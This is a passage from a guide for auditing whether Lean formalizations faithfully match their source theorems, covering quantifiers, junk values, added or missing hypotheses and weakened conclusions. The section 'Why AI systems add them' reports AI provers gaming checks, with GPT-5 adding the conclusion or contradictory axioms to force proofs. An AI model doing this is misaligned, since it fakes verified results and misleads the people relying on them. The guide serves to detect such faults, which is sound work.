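The condition in the source concerns one particular loop, the image of γ under g. The Lean version lets us choose any loop at g(x) as γ₀, and it never uses γ after introducing it. We can always choose the constant loop, so the condition always holds. The theorem then reduces to the claim that g has a logarithm exactly when it is never 0. This is false, because g(z) = z on ℂ∖{0} is never 0 but has no logarithm.

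Three reviewers rejected the translation, with scores of 5, 4 and 3 out of 10. The agent had been revising its code with feedback from Lean, and Zhang and colleagues use the case to warn that such repairs can produce valid code with the wrong meaning. A possible explanation is that Lean requires a proof of continuity before it accepts the image of γ as a path, and asking for "some path" avoids having to give one.

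Requiring that γ₀(t) = g(γ(t)) for all t would tie γ₀ to γ, but it wouldn't fix the translation. The condition would still always hold, because γ₀ is a path in the whole of ℂ, where every loop can shrink to a point. The path has to stay in ℂ∖{0}. An auditor should keep reading after finding one fault, because correcting it may still leave a condition that always holds.

### When a constant becomes a parameter

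A translation can also look as if it has lost a "there exists" when it hasn't. For example, `PowerBounded M a`, the Lean version of Butcher's stable matrices, takes the bound M as a parameter. The language model labelled this definition Different. Meek and colleagues were right to call it faithful, but its effect on a theorem depends on where the theorem introduces M. In the table, Q stands for any conclusion that doesn't mention M.

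| Textbook | Lean | Same claim? |
|---|---|---|
| a is stable | `: ∃ M, PowerBounded M a` | Yes |
| a is stable | `(M : ℝ) : PowerBounded M a` | No. Every real number would have to be a bound, even −1. |
| If a is stable, then Q | `(M : ℝ) (h : PowerBounded M a) : Q` | Yes, for the same reason as with n = 2k above |
| If every matrix in S is stable, then Q | `(M : ℝ) (h : ∀ a ∈ S, PowerBounded M a) : Q` | No. One M has to bound the powers of every matrix in S. |

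The difference in the last row is the easiest to miss. Let S contain, for every real number t, the 2 × 2 matrix with t in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. Each matrix squares to zero, so each one is stable, but its bound has to grow with |t|, so no single M works for all of them. The textbook's theorem covers this S, but the Lean theorem doesn't. Lean may well accept a proof of the narrower theorem, so a finished proof would not reveal the difference.

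### Checking the quantifiers

An auditor can catch most of these mistakes with pencil and paper:

1. **Write out the quantifiers of both statements in order.** Include the ones that the prose leaves out, and the "for all"s that Lean takes from the variable list, from the top of the file or from unknown names. For the loops in case A-005, the source gives "for all x, for all γ", and Lean gives "for all x, for all γ, there exists γ₀".
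2. **Next to each "there exists", note which variables it may depend on.** These are the "for all" variables that come before it. Compare them with the source, then try the easiest choice, such as zero, the empty set or a path that never moves. If that choice always works and the source is a serious theorem, something is probably wrong.
3. **Check that the statement uses every variable it introduces.** In case A-005, γ fails this test. Labels of hypotheses, such as `h`, don't count, since usually only the proof refers to them.

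Checking for unused variables is quick, but it can't replace comparing dependencies. Both claims about the bound C use x and C, and only the order of the quantifiers shows that one of the claims is trivial.

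## Missing hypotheses and side conditions

After the quantifiers, an auditor checks the side conditions. If the Lean statement lacks one, the auditor has to find out why. The translator may have dropped a hypothesis that the source states. The author may have left it to convention or stated it on an earlier page. Or the published theorem may lack it too, and be false as printed.

| Where the condition is | Example | If Lean omits it | If Lean includes it |
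|---|---|---|---|
| In the source statement | "for every positive integer n" | Reject, unless the theorem is true without it | Pass |
| In a convention, or elsewhere in the source | "997 points" means 997 different points | Reject, with the same exception | Pass, and note where the condition comes from |
| Nowhere in the source | Bhargava's theorem needs n ≥ 3 | The Lean statement is false, like the printed one | Treat it as a repair, and record a counterexample to the printed version |

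### Conditions that the source states

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, examined five collections of Lean problems that researchers use to test AI provers. One problem, from a collection of 5,560 called FormalMath, is about a sequence a₁, a₂, a₃, … For every positive integer n, the terms a_d for which d divides n add up to 2ⁿ. The task is to prove that n always divides aₙ. The Lean version is:

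```lean
theorem algebra_56552 (a : ℕ → ℕ)
    (ha : ∀ n, ∑ d in n.divisors, a d = 2 ^ n) :
    ∀ n, n ∣ a n := by sorry
```

As Ammanamanchi and colleagues point out, this doesn't exclude n = 0. Mathlib defines the set of divisors of 0 to be empty, so for n = 0 the hypothesis `ha` becomes 0 = 2⁰, that is, 0 = 1, which no sequence satisfies. The theorem is therefore vacuous, and a prover can complete the proof without any reasoning about divisibility.

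The condition "n > 0" has to appear in both the hypothesis and the conclusion. If it were added only to the hypothesis, the conclusion would still cover n = 0, where it means that 0 divides a₀, which is true only if a₀ = 0. The corrected hypothesis doesn't restrict a₀, so the theorem would be false. In general, dropping a restriction inside a hypothesis makes the hypothesis harder to satisfy and the theorem weaker, while dropping one from the conclusion makes the theorem stronger and often false.

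A dropped hypothesis can be harmless, as it was in Butcher's Theorem 523A. In an exercise from Axler's linear algebra textbook, T is a linear map from a finite-dimensional space V to a space W. The exercise is to prove that V has a subspace U such that T maps U onto the whole range of T, and zero is the only vector in U that T sends to zero. The Lean version in ProofNet omits "finite-dimensional", which Ammanamanchi and colleagues count as a fault on the grounds that the result can fail in infinite dimensions.

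The Lean statement is true in every dimension. The vectors that T sends to zero form a subspace, and every subspace of a vector space has a complement, which is a suitable U. The proof for infinite dimensions needs the axiom of choice, which is one of Lean's three standard axioms. The Lean statement is therefore Stronger than the exercise, and it should pass.

### A value for every expression

On paper, 1/x is undefined when x = 0, so a reader assumes x ≠ 0 wherever 1/x appears. In Lean, a function has to return a value for every input of the right type, and division accepts any two numbers. The designers therefore had to give 1/0 a value, and they chose 0. Lean users call such placeholders junk values.

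| Expression | Has its usual meaning when | Lean's value otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| a − b in the natural numbers | b ≤ a | 0 |
| a / b | b ≠ 0 | 0 |
| a % b, the remainder when b divides a | b ≠ 0 | a |
| √x for real x | x ≥ 0 | 0 |
| log x for real x | x > 0 | 0 if x = 0, log \|x\| if x < 0 |
| A⁻¹ for a square matrix A | A is invertible | the zero matrix |
| the integral of f | f is integrable | 0 |

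The Lean Language Reference's *Natural Numbers* gives the values in the first three rows for natural numbers, with examples such as 8 − 20 = 0 and 5 % 0 = 5. These values are worth looking up, since Ammanamanchi and colleagues list the logarithm of every negative number as 0, but Mathlib's definition makes log(−e) equal to 1.

These choices don't make Lean inconsistent, because the theorems about an operation include the conditions they need. For example, Mathlib's theorem that x/x = 1 has the hypothesis x ≠ 0. Lean could instead require a proof that the divisor is nonzero for every division. A contributor to the Zulip Chat Archive (2025), the record of the Lean community's forum, suggests trying this with 1/((2/3) + (4/5)), which would need three such proofs.

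The drawback is that Lean gives no error message when a translator forgets a side condition. What happens instead depends on the statement:

- (a + b)/c = a/c + b/c stays true without the condition c ≠ 0, since at c = 0 it becomes 0 = 0 + 0. Buzzard calls this the canonical example in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023).
- x/x = 1 becomes false, since at x = 0 it means 0 = 1.
- "There is a real number x with 1/x = 0" becomes true, with x = 0, although on paper it is false.

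Subtraction in the natural numbers causes the same trouble. In an example by Oliver Nash in the Zulip Chat Archive (2023), Lean accepts 12³ − (10³ + 9³) = 0, although the left side is 1728 − 1729, which is −1 in the integers.

In another FormalMath problem, junk values reverse the answer. M is the set of numbers a² + 1 and N is the set of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive integers. Since b² − 4b + 5 = (b − 2)² + 1, N consists of 1, 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on. M is the same set without 1, so M is strictly contained in N. The Lean version uses natural numbers, so b² − 4b is 0 for b = 1, 2 and 3 as well as for b = 4, and all four values give 5. N therefore loses 1 and 2 and is strictly contained in M. Ammanamanchi and colleagues identify the truncated subtraction as the fault. An auditor can find it by calculating the first few elements of each set.

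Division of natural numbers also discards the remainder, even when the divisor isn't zero. One problem is to find the smallest integer n with 1/2 < n/9, which is 5. With natural-number division, 1/2 is 0 and n/9 is 0 until n reaches 9, so the answer changes to 9.

### Case A-030: a matrix group without an identity

Zhang and colleagues' case A-030, the matrix group exercise, shows how a junk value can break even a very simple proof. The task is to prove that a non-empty set G of n × n matrices, closed under products and inverses, contains the identity matrix I. In the usual one-line proof, we choose any A in G. Then A⁻¹ is in G, so AA⁻¹ = I is too.

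The Lean hypotheses follow the exercise closely. But in Lean AA⁻¹ = I holds only when A is invertible, and none of the hypotheses require this, so the proof fails for the set that contains only the zero matrix. Excluding this one set is not enough, because for n ≥ 2 the set of all non-invertible matrices is another counterexample. A product of non-invertible matrices is non-invertible, and the Lean inverse of each one is the zero matrix, which is also in the set. Requiring every matrix in G to be invertible would fix the statement, as would taking the matrices from Mathlib's type of invertible matrices.

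Zhang and colleagues report that the two reviewers who gave low scores had noticed Mathlib's convention for inverses. The third reviewer mistakenly gave full marks, which is understandable because every phrase in the exercise has a match in the Lean code except the parenthetical "i.e., a matrix group".

### Conditions that the source leaves unsaid

A-030 needs a condition that the author left to convention. Such conditions are easy to miss because the auditor also supplies them without thinking. In one competition problem, 997 points lie in a plane, someone marks the midpoint of every pair in red, and the task is to show that there are at least 1991 red points. An early Lean version in CombiBench, a set of 100 combinatorics problems, did not require the points to be distinct. If all 997 coincide, there is only one red point. The corrected version requires distinct points and no longer pairs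 each point with itself, which would have counted the original points as red and made the claim slightly easier.

Reviewers can miss an omitted hypothesis. Three of them read the Lean translation in Zhang and colleagues' case A-008, which omits the hypothesis a ≤ b and is false when b < a, and the majority judged it faithful. A simpler theorem shows how this can happen. If f(x) ≤ g(x) for every x in the interval [a, b], then the integral of f from a to b is at most the integral of g. On paper, the notation [a, b] implies a ≤ b, but Lean allows a = 1 and b = 0. No x satisfies 1 ≤ x ≤ 0, so the hypothesis holds for any two functions. With f = 0 and g = 1, the integrals from 1 to 0 are 0 and −1, so the conclusion becomes 0 ≤ −1, which is false.

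The majority also accepted case A-094, whose Lean statement uses the wrong structure. It requires a group to be isomorphic to the integers modulo 2p under multiplication, which is impossible because 0 has no multiplicative inverse.

Sometimes the condition was in the book but not in the extract that the translator received. Of the 18 source statements that Zhang and colleagues flag as defective, seven lost context during extraction. One lacks the hypothesis that every set in a certain family contains the point x₀, and another mentions an interval "as above" that the extract never defines. In *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025) found similar gaps in the informal problems of miniF2F, a set of 488 competition problems, and went back to the original competition wording when a problem was incomplete. Auditors should also check the original source, because a necessary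 hypothesis in the formal statement can look like an addition when compared only with the extract.

Research papers rely on convention even more. While working on the Annals papers, Browning and colleagues were surprised to find that habits in some fields make papers harder to formalize directly. Authors write for experts and may not mention, for example, that their sets and functions are measurable. (A measurable set is one that behaves well enough to have a length, area or volume.) The main theorem of a paper by Alex Cohen needs two sets X and Y to be measurable but doesn't include this condition. Browning and colleagues noticed the omission in their own review and confirmed with Cohen that the condition was intended. Lean would not have reported it, since Mathlib's measures also give a value to non-measurable sets.

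Terms with several meanings, such as "solution" and "Fourier transform", can also hide a side condition. A Fourier transform may be an explicit function or a distribution, which is more general than a function.

The Fourier transform of the constant function 1 depends on which definition is used. As a distribution, the transform is concentrated at the point 0. Under the explicit formula, the transform is an integral that doesn't converge, and Lean gives such integrals the value 0, so the transform is 0 everywhere. A Lean theorem that uses the explicit formula therefore needs either the hypothesis that the function is integrable or a check that the claim still holds when the integral is 0.

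### Slips in published theorems

Browning and colleagues' list of ten slips, several of which AI auditors found, shows where published theorems tend to lack a condition.

Theorem 2.25 in *Lorentzian Polynomials*, by Petter Brändén and June Huh, states that one set of degree-d polynomials in n variables is the closure of another, meaning that it consists of the other set together with its limits. The paper allows n and d to be any non-negative integers. For n = 0 and d = 2, each polynomial in the smaller set must have a matrix of second derivatives with exactly one positive eigenvalue. With no variables, this matrix is 0 × 0 and has no eigenvalues, so the smaller set and its closure are empty. But the larger set contains the zero polynomial, so the theorem as stated fails in this case.

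Theorem 1.1 in a paper by Keith Frankston, Jeff Kahn, Bhargav Narayanan and Jinyoung Park bounds a probability from above by an expression with the factor log ℓ(F), where ℓ(F) is a whole number. When ℓ(F) = 1, the bound is 0 but the probability is positive, so the theorem needs the hypothesis ℓ(F) ≥ 2.

The proof of Theorem 1.2 in a paper by Jinyoung Park and Huy Tuan Pham ends by deriving an inequality of the form E ≥ cE with c > 1 and treating it as a contradiction. This is a contradiction only if the expected value E is positive and finite, since 0 ≥ c · 0 is true, but the theorem statement doesn't include that assumption. Similarly, a theorem by Larry Guth and James Maynard needs T > 1, because its inequality may fail at T = 1.

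Theorem 1.1 in a paper by Javier Fernández de Bobadilla and Tomasz Pełka needs certain constant coefficients to be zero. Its statement omits this condition, but the abstract and Corollary 1.3 include it, so the omission is something between a slip and a convention. An auditor who read only the theorem would wrongly accuse the translator of adding an assumption.

Half of the ten slips concern a very small or empty case, such as Bhargava's n = 2 and the empty set in the theorem by Gowers, Green, Manners and Tao. Textbook statements can fail in such cases too. Nine of Zhang and colleagues' 18 flagged statements are false as printed in the book. Two of those nine are about when a product X × Y of topological spaces is compact, and they fail when one space is empty and the other is not compact.

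### Finding the missing condition

An auditor can look for missing conditions in three ways.

1. **Match the hypotheses.** List every condition in the source, including those in the surrounding text and in phrases such as "matrix group" or "997 points". Then find each one in Lean, either as a hypothesis or in a type.
2. **List every operation that isn't always defined on paper, and ask what protects it.** The table of junk values covers the common ones. The protection may be a hypothesis such as b ≠ 0, or a type such as the positive integers. If there is none, work out what the statement means at the junk value.
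3. **Try extreme cases.** Substitute 0, 1 and the empty set, and swap the endpoints of intervals. Do this in the hypotheses as well as in the conclusion, since an impossible hypothesis makes the theorem vacuous. If Lean's version fails where the source's holds, the translation has lost a condition. If both fail, the source probably lacks it.

Programs can help find missing hypotheses. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote one that looks for divisions, subtractions, square roots and similar operations. For a division by b, it tries to prove b ≠ 0 from the other hypotheses and warns if it can't. In FormalMath it flagged 1,127 possible divisions by zero, 582 subtractions of natural numbers, and 351 uses of functions such as √ and log. Another of their programs tests statements on small values, such as the integers from −10 to 10. It found counterexamples to 55 FormalMath statements.

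A warning doesn't always indicate an error. When the researchers checked 55 warnings from ProverBench by hand, 42 of the operations had no protection, but the other 13 were protected in a form that the program didn't detect. Some unprotected operations are also harmless, as with (a + b)/c.

The program can also accept a condition that is too weak. For an inverse, it checks for a proof that x ≠ 0. That is enough for a real number, but many non-zero matrices have no inverse, so for A-030 the auditor would still have to know that the right condition is invertibility.

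## Assumptions added without notice

A translation can also have too many hypotheses. The extra ones are easy to overlook because they make the code look more careful and Lean accepts them.

A source statement can be written as "H implies C", where H is its hypotheses and C its conclusion. If the translator adds an assumption A, the Lean theorem becomes "H and A together imply C". This theorem follows from the source statement but doesn't imply it, because it doesn't cover the cases where H holds and A does not. For example, if the source claims that x² ≥ x for every integer x, a Lean version with the added hypothesis `(hx : 0 < x)` doesn't cover −3.

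An added assumption is harmless if it follows from the source's hypotheses. For example, every group with a prime number of elements is commutative, so a theorem about such groups is no weaker if it also assumes commutativity. To check whether an added assumption narrows the theorem, the auditor looks for an object that satisfies the source's hypotheses but not the added assumption.

### Why AI systems add them

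An extra hypothesis can stand in for the hard part of a proof. In Meek and colleagues' project, an automatic check stopped the AI system from increasing the total number of `sorry`s. A system can pass this check by moving an unproved step into the hypotheses, so the check clearly creates an incentive to add them. The finished code had no `sorry`s and no added axioms, but added hypotheses were one of the recurring faults in its statements. Meek and colleagues don't attribute these faults to the check.

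*Do LLMs Game Formalization?* gives more direct evidence, from 303 logic puzzles in English. In one experiment, a model first translated a puzzle's premises into Lean axioms and its conclusion into a theorem. It then had to prove the theorem without changing the translation. Over three runs of each puzzle, GPT-5 broke this rule and added axioms in 107 cases, two of them on faulty puzzles. In the other 105 cases, it added the conclusion itself as an axiom 59 times and an axiom that created a contradiction 12 times.

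GPT-5 seems to have added axioms mainly when it was stuck. It did so on 88 puzzles, but on 73 of them only in some runs, and those runs took more attempts on average (2.06 against 1.31). DeepSeek-R1 added an axiom only once. When the models wrote the translation and proof in a single pass, both usually reported failure rather than force a proof. These are 2025 models working on puzzles, so the rates may not apply to newer systems or to textbooks.

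An extra assumption can also make an error message go away. If Lean reports that it can't find a proof that a space E is complete, adding `[CompleteSpace E]` fixes the error but restricts the theorem to complete spaces. Zhang and colleagues measured how error messages affect translations in general. Without tools, GPT-5.2 produced compiling translations of 54 of their 227 statements, and the LLM judges rejected 9 of them. With Lean's feedback it produced 203, and the judges rejected 76. The rejections cover every kind of mistake, not just added assumptions, but they show that much of what a model does to get a statement to compile changes its meaning.

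### Extra hypotheses in plain sight

Butcher states Theorem 514A without any bound on a matrix norm, but the Lean version adds one as a hypothesis named `h_norm_obligation`. In proof assistants, an "obligation" is something that remains to be proved, so the name suggests that the system left this step to whoever uses the theorem. Meek and colleagues found the same fault in the Lean versions of Definitions 530B and 530C, which require a Lipschitz condition and an explicit method (one that computes each intermediate value from earlier ones). Butcher gives both definitions unconditionally.

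Theorem 520B is a less clear case. Its Lean version adds `h_inv`, which requires a matrix to be invertible, and `hY_stage`, an equation for the stages, the intermediate values that a method computes within one step. Meek and colleagues count both as added hypotheses. But if Butcher's formula contains the inverse of that matrix, invertibility is an unstated side condition of the original theorem. And if Butcher defines the stages by that equation, `hY_stage` only specifies what Y stands for. An auditor should reread the preceding pages of the book before rejecting the Lean version.

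A useful experiment is to delete the suspicious hypothesis and see whether the theorem survives. Che, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ProofPatch*, describe a tool that does this. Their example is a function `clamp lo hi x`, which moves an integer x into the interval from lo to hi by computing max(lo, min(hi, x)). Two theorems about it assume lo ≤ hi:

- The result is at most hi. Without the assumption this is false: for lo = 1, hi = 0 and x = 1, the result is 1.
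- The result is at least lo. The original proof still works without the assumption, since the maximum of lo and anything else is at least lo.

The informal version of the second theorem doesn't mention lo ≤ hi, so the reviewer in the example rejects the Lean version.

| Without the hypothesis | Likely explanation | What the auditor should do |
|---|---|---|
| The proof still works | The theorem never needed it | Ask for its removal, unless the source states it too |
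| There is a counterexample | The source relies on context or is false, or a Lean convention makes the condition necessary | Find where the condition comes from |
| Neither a proof nor a counterexample turns up | The hypothesis may replace work that the source's proof does | Reject, unless the source supplies it |

The exception in the first row matters because textbooks also state hypotheses they don't need, as Butcher does in Theorem 523A. Che and colleagues ran their checks on 1,527 statements that people had already labelled faithful or unfaithful. Eight of the ten false alarms came from redundant hypotheses in faithful statements.

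### Assumptions in square brackets

Typeclass constraints are easy to skim because every Lean theorem about algebra begins with a row of them. Lagrange's theorem says that the size of a subgroup divides the size of the whole finite group. Here is a version with a fault:

```lean
theorem lagrange {G : Type} [CommGroup G] [Finite G]
    (H : Subgroup G) : Nat.card H ∣ Nat.card G := by sorry
```

If the source theorem is about groups, the correct constraint is `[Group G]`. Using `CommGroup` instead restricts the theorem to commutative groups, which excludes the group of six rearrangements of three objects. The constraint may also be declared at the top of the file, as the variables are in Erdős Problem 944, in which case it doesn't appear in the text of the theorem.

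Some bracketed assumptions don't exclude any types. `[DecidableEq α]` requires a way to decide whether two elements of α are equal, but Lean's standard axioms provide one for every type, so an auditor can accept it. `[Nonempty α]`, however, excludes empty types.

Brackets can also give one type two unrelated structures. `[NormedAddCommGroup V]` gives V an addition and a length for each vector. If the translator also writes `[AddCommGroup V]`, V gets a second addition, and no assumption connects it to the first. When Lean uses the second addition for x + y and the first structure for lengths, even |x + y| ≤ |x| + |y| can fail.

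A clash can arise without an extra bracket, because many types in Mathlib already come with operations. In Zhang and colleagues' case A-094, which compares a group with the integers modulo 2p, the translation uses the multiplication on `ZMod (2 * p)` instead of the addition. Mathlib's `Multiplicative (ZMod (2 * p))`, which treats the addition as a multiplication, would have avoided the clash.

Claude Opus 5.5 made a similar mistake with a formula for the number of commutative groups with n elements, where isomorphic groups count as one. For n = 4 the answer is 2. The translation counts the commutative group structures on `Fin n`, the set {0, …, n − 1}, up to isomorphism. But `Fin n` already has a multiplication in Mathlib, and Lean used that one in every comparison, so all the structures counted as isomorphic and the total was always 1.

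The code looks the same whichever multiplication Lean uses. To see which one it is, an auditor can turn on the option `pp.explicit`, which makes Lean print the arguments it normally hides.

### Case B-081: convergence in any order

The definition of a library term can also contain an assumption. In case B-081, a Lean hypothesis about a series of real numbers b₀ + b₁ + b₂ + … is written `HasSum b t`. The name suggests that the series has the sum t, which in a textbook means that the sum of the first n terms approaches t as n grows.

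Mathlib's `HasSum` does not depend on the order of the terms. For every margin of error, it requires a finite set of terms such that every finite set containing it has a sum within that margin of t. A series of real numbers meets this condition only if it converges absolutely, meaning that |b₀| + |b₁| + |b₂| + … also converges, and the source does not assume absolute convergence.

The alternating harmonic series 1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … shows the difference. Added in order, its terms approach ln 2, about 0.693. But take any finite set of its terms, and add positive terms that are not yet in the set. The positive terms 1 + 1/3 + 1/5 + … grow beyond every bound, so we can push the sum as far from ln 2 as we like. `HasSum` is therefore false for this series, whatever t is, and a theorem with `HasSum` as a hypothesis doesn't cover it. The textbook notion of convergence takes more code:

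```lean
Filter.Tendsto (fun n => ∑ i ∈ Finset.range n, b i)
  Filter.atTop (nhds t)
```

Both LLM judges and two of the three reviewers accepted the translation, with the three reviewers scoring it 5, 10 and 10. A later check in Lean showed that it was unfaithful. The mistake is hard to see because the source and the code both have a hypothesis about a sum, so nothing looks added.

Unordered sums are fine when the source assumes absolute convergence. Case B-050, for example, is the theorem that rearranging an absolutely convergent series doesn't change its sum. Its translation uses Mathlib's unordered sums, and all three reviewers rightly accepted it. In a conclusion, `HasSum` strengthens the theorem instead of weakening it as in B-081, because it claims more than ordinary convergence, and the stronger theorem may be false.

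### Axioms and assumed conclusions

The line `axiom h : P` makes Lean accept P without proof. Every later theorem in the file can use P, although P doesn't appear in its statement. Ammanamanchi and colleagues report 199 findings about axioms in ProverBench and none in the other four collections they examined.

Axioms are the easiest added assumptions to catch, because `#print axioms` lists them. Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu's *ProofGate* checked 635 published proofs by two AI provers. It found no `sorry`s, and no additional axioms except those that require trusting Lean's compiler, which 11 proofs needed. Che and colleagues' tool can block any change to a project that makes a theorem depend on an axiom outside an approved list. These checks don't catch assumptions added as hypotheses, because hypotheses are a legitimate part of a theorem.

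The worst hypothesis to add is the conclusion. Suppose the source claims that if n² is even, then n is even, and the Lean version is:

```lean
theorem even_of_even_sq (n : ℕ) (h₁ : Even (n ^ 2))
    (h₂ : Even n) : Even n := h₂
```

This assumption is easy to spot, but others like it may be less obvious. `h₂` could instead say that n = k + k for some k, which is what `Even n` means. Or the theorem could be about a new type of "stable methods" whose definition already includes the bound that the theorem is supposed to establish. If the proof of a serious theorem is one line that cites a hypothesis, the auditor should reread that hypothesis.

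### Contradictory hypotheses

When a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other, the theorem is vacuous and any conclusion follows. An early version of a CombiBench problem shows how little it takes. The problem is about an infinite word W in two letters that repeats with smallest period N, where N > 2ⁿ. The hypotheses about N are:

```lean
(hN : 2 ^ n.1 < N)
(hW : Function.Periodic W N)
(hW' : ∀ N' < N, ¬Function.Periodic W N')
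```

The last line is meant to require that no number smaller than N is a period. But it also covers N' = 0, and shifting a word by 0 places leaves it unchanged. Since N is greater than 0, `hW'` is always false. The hypothesis needs the restriction N' > 0.

There are two tests for contradictory hypotheses, and they work in opposite directions.

An auditor can check whether a theorem's hypotheses contradict each other by replacing its conclusion with `False` and looking for a proof. If Lean accepts one, the hypotheses can't all hold. Che and colleagues' tool runs this test on every statement, and it easily finds the contradiction in a pair such as n < 3 and 5 < n. If the search finds no proof, the hypotheses may still be contradictory.

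An auditor can check that hypotheses are consistent by finding one object that satisfies them all. In the word problem, n = 1 and the word …abbabbabb…, whose smallest period is 3, satisfy the first two hypotheses. Checking the third for N' = 0, 1 and 2 reveals the error. With the restriction N' > 0, the same word satisfies every hypothesis, so the corrected hypotheses are consistent.

An example used to show that a theorem's hypotheses are consistent should be one that the source is really about. The hypotheses "S is a finite set of integers" and "if x is in S, so is x + 1" are consistent, but only the empty set satisfies them, so a theorem with these hypotheses is nearly as useless as a vacuous one.

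Automatic checks for contradictions and counterexamples seldom raise false alarms, but they miss most errors. Che and colleagues' checks flagged 47 of the 1,527 labelled statements, and only two of those had been labelled faithful. Both are false at n = 0, so the labels may well be wrong. But the checks caught only about 5% of the unfaithful statements, because most of the others were consistent and true. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) notes that developers who generate training data for AI provers also screen out contradictory hypotheses, but that such filters don't identify which part of a statement is wrong.

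### When the context supplies the assumption

A Lean statement must include conditions that a book can leave to the reader, so a hypothesis missing from the printed sentence is not always an added assumption. It may come from the preceding text, which Meek and colleagues' grading rules allow.

The context that supplies an assumption can also be a convention about notation. On paper, the identity n − m + m = n for natural numbers implicitly assumes m ≤ n, because n − m is a natural number only in that case. In Lean, 0 − 1 + 1 equals 1, so the theorem is false without `(h : m ≤ n)`. A translator who adds this hypothesis makes the source's meaning explicit.

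A repair to a false source statement is harder to grade. Claude Opus 5.5 added the missing hypotheses to three false textbook statements in Zhang and colleagues' set. One of them needed a space to be Hausdorff, meaning that any two points have neighbourhoods that don't overlap. GPT-5.2, acting as the judge, rejected all three repairs and gave full marks to another model's literal translations, which are false. On a fourth false statement, it accepted the repair and rejected the literal version.

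A human auditor can be more consistent by tracing every hypothesis to a sentence in the source, a convention of the field, or a counterexample to the printed claim. By this standard, `h_inv` and `hY_stage` in Theorem 520B are acceptable only if the auditor can point to the lines in Butcher that supply them.

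## The strength of the conclusion

A formal statement can have the right quantifiers and exactly the source's hypotheses but still establish less than the source claims because its conclusion is weaker. Given the same hypotheses, one conclusion is weaker than another if it follows from the other but doesn't imply it. An added hypothesis also weakens a theorem, but it gives the auditor an extra line of code to notice, whereas omitting part of the conclusion adds nothing to the code.

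| What happened | Source | Lean version |
|---|---|---|
| Half of an "if and only if" | n² is even if and only if n is even | If n is even, then n² is even |
| Existence without uniqueness | Exactly one real x has x³ = 2 | Some real x has x³ = 2 |
| One part of several | An inequality, and when equality holds | The inequality |
| Special cases | A result for every n | The result for n = 1 to 7 |
| A looser constant | For x ≥ 0, sin x is within x³/6 of x | For x ≥ 0, sin x is within x³ of x |
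| A tautology | The side length is 16√3 | 16√3 = 16√3 |

Each Lean version follows from the source, so if the source is true, the Lean version has a proof too.

### Missing halves and missing parts

A formal statement that keeps only one direction of an "if and only if" sometimes omits nearly all of the theorem's content. Hall's marriage theorem, for example, is about a finite group of people, each of whom can do some of the available jobs. Everyone can have a different suitable job if and only if every k people can, between them, do at least k jobs. The "if" direction is the hard part to prove, while "only if" takes one line, since k people with different jobs have k jobs between them. In Lean, the full theorem and the easy half can differ by a single symbol, `↔` or `→`.

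*Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports that its first author compared seven successful formalizations of results from research articles with the originals and found that one covered only one direction of an equivalence. The audit recorded this as an "approximation". Under the two-question test it is Different, because one direction does not imply both.

Uniqueness is also easy to lose, because in Lean "there is exactly one" is written `∃!` and "there is at least one" is written `∃`. By a standard theorem, the differential equation y′ = f(x, y) with a given starting value has exactly one solution near the start if f is continuous and satisfies a Lipschitz condition in y. Continuity alone guarantees a solution, but not a unique one. For example, y′ = 3y^(2/3) with y(0) = 0 has the solutions y = 0 and y = x³. A Lean version with `∃` would therefore omit the part of the conclusion that needs the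 Lipschitz condition. If a hypothesis seems unnecessary, an auditor should check whether it is needed for something missing from the formal conclusion.

Problems with several tasks often lose one. Problem 6 of the 1983 International Mathematical Olympiad is to prove that a²b(a − b) + b²c(b − c) + c²a(c − a) ≥ 0 when a, b and c are the sides of a triangle, and to determine when equality occurs. Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that several widely used Lean versions contain only the inequality. A repaired version, which writes d for the long expression, concludes:

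```lean
0 ≤ d ∧ (d = 0 ↔ (a = b ∧ b = c))
```

Equality therefore holds exactly when the triangle is equilateral. In another Olympiad problem, from 1981, three rules define a function f, and the task is to find f(4, 1981). The conclusion of the Lean version is instead the formula f(4, y + 1) = 2^(f(4, y) + 3) − 3. This is the main step towards the answer, but a solver still has to work out that f(4, 0) = 13 and apply the formula 1,981 times.

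Definitions can be incomplete too. Butcher's Definition 312A is about Runge–Kutta methods, which advance a numerical solution in steps, each with several intermediate stages. It uses rooted trees, branching diagrams that stand for terms in the Taylor series of the solution. For each tree t, four linked equations define the elementary weight Φ(t) and, for each stage i, the internal weight Φᵢ(t) and the derivative weight (ΦᵢD)(t). The Lean version defines only `derivativeWeight`. Butcher's conditions for the accuracy of a method are equations about Φ(t), so stating them in Lean requires writing the missing definition first.

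Similarly, Definition 356B explains what it means for a method to be DJ-reducible (roughly, to have stages that don't affect the result) and how to construct the reduced method. The Lean version has only the first part. Incomplete translations like these were the most common fault in the sample that Meek and colleagues checked by hand. Before rejecting one, an auditor should search the rest of the project, because a translator may have put the other parts in separate declarations.

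### Why seven cases are not a theorem

The seven Lean theorems for Butcher's Theorem 550A cover doubly companion matrices only up to size 7 × 7. Multiplying everything out may be enough to prove the result for a fixed small size, but the general theorem needs an argument that works for every size at once.

Adding more theorems like these seven would not prove the claim for every n. Any finite list has a largest case, and a claim can hold up to that case and then fail. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39, but for n = 40 it is 41². Mathematicians can get from one case to all of them by induction, but they must also prove that each case implies the next. That is itself a claim about every n, and none of the seven theorems contains it.

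Splitting a theorem into cases is fine if the cases cover everything, as x < 0 and x ≥ 0 do. A finite list can also be enough if every other case reduces to one on the list. To show that n² never leaves remainder 2 or 3 on division by 4, we only need to check n = 0, 1, 2 and 3, because the remainder of n² depends only on the remainder of n. The Lean code has to prove the reduction as well as the four cases.

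A type can restrict a theorem less visibly than a list of sizes. In one exercise from Axler's textbook, the vector space may be real or complex, as an earlier page explains. The ProofNet version covers only complex spaces, an error that *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* uses as its opening example. A theorem about complex spaces may fail for real ones. For example, zero is the only linear map on a complex space that sends every vector to one perpendicular to it, but in the real plane a 90° rotation does this too. The corrected version uses Mathlib's `RCLike`, which covers both kinds of space.

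### True statements that omit the problem

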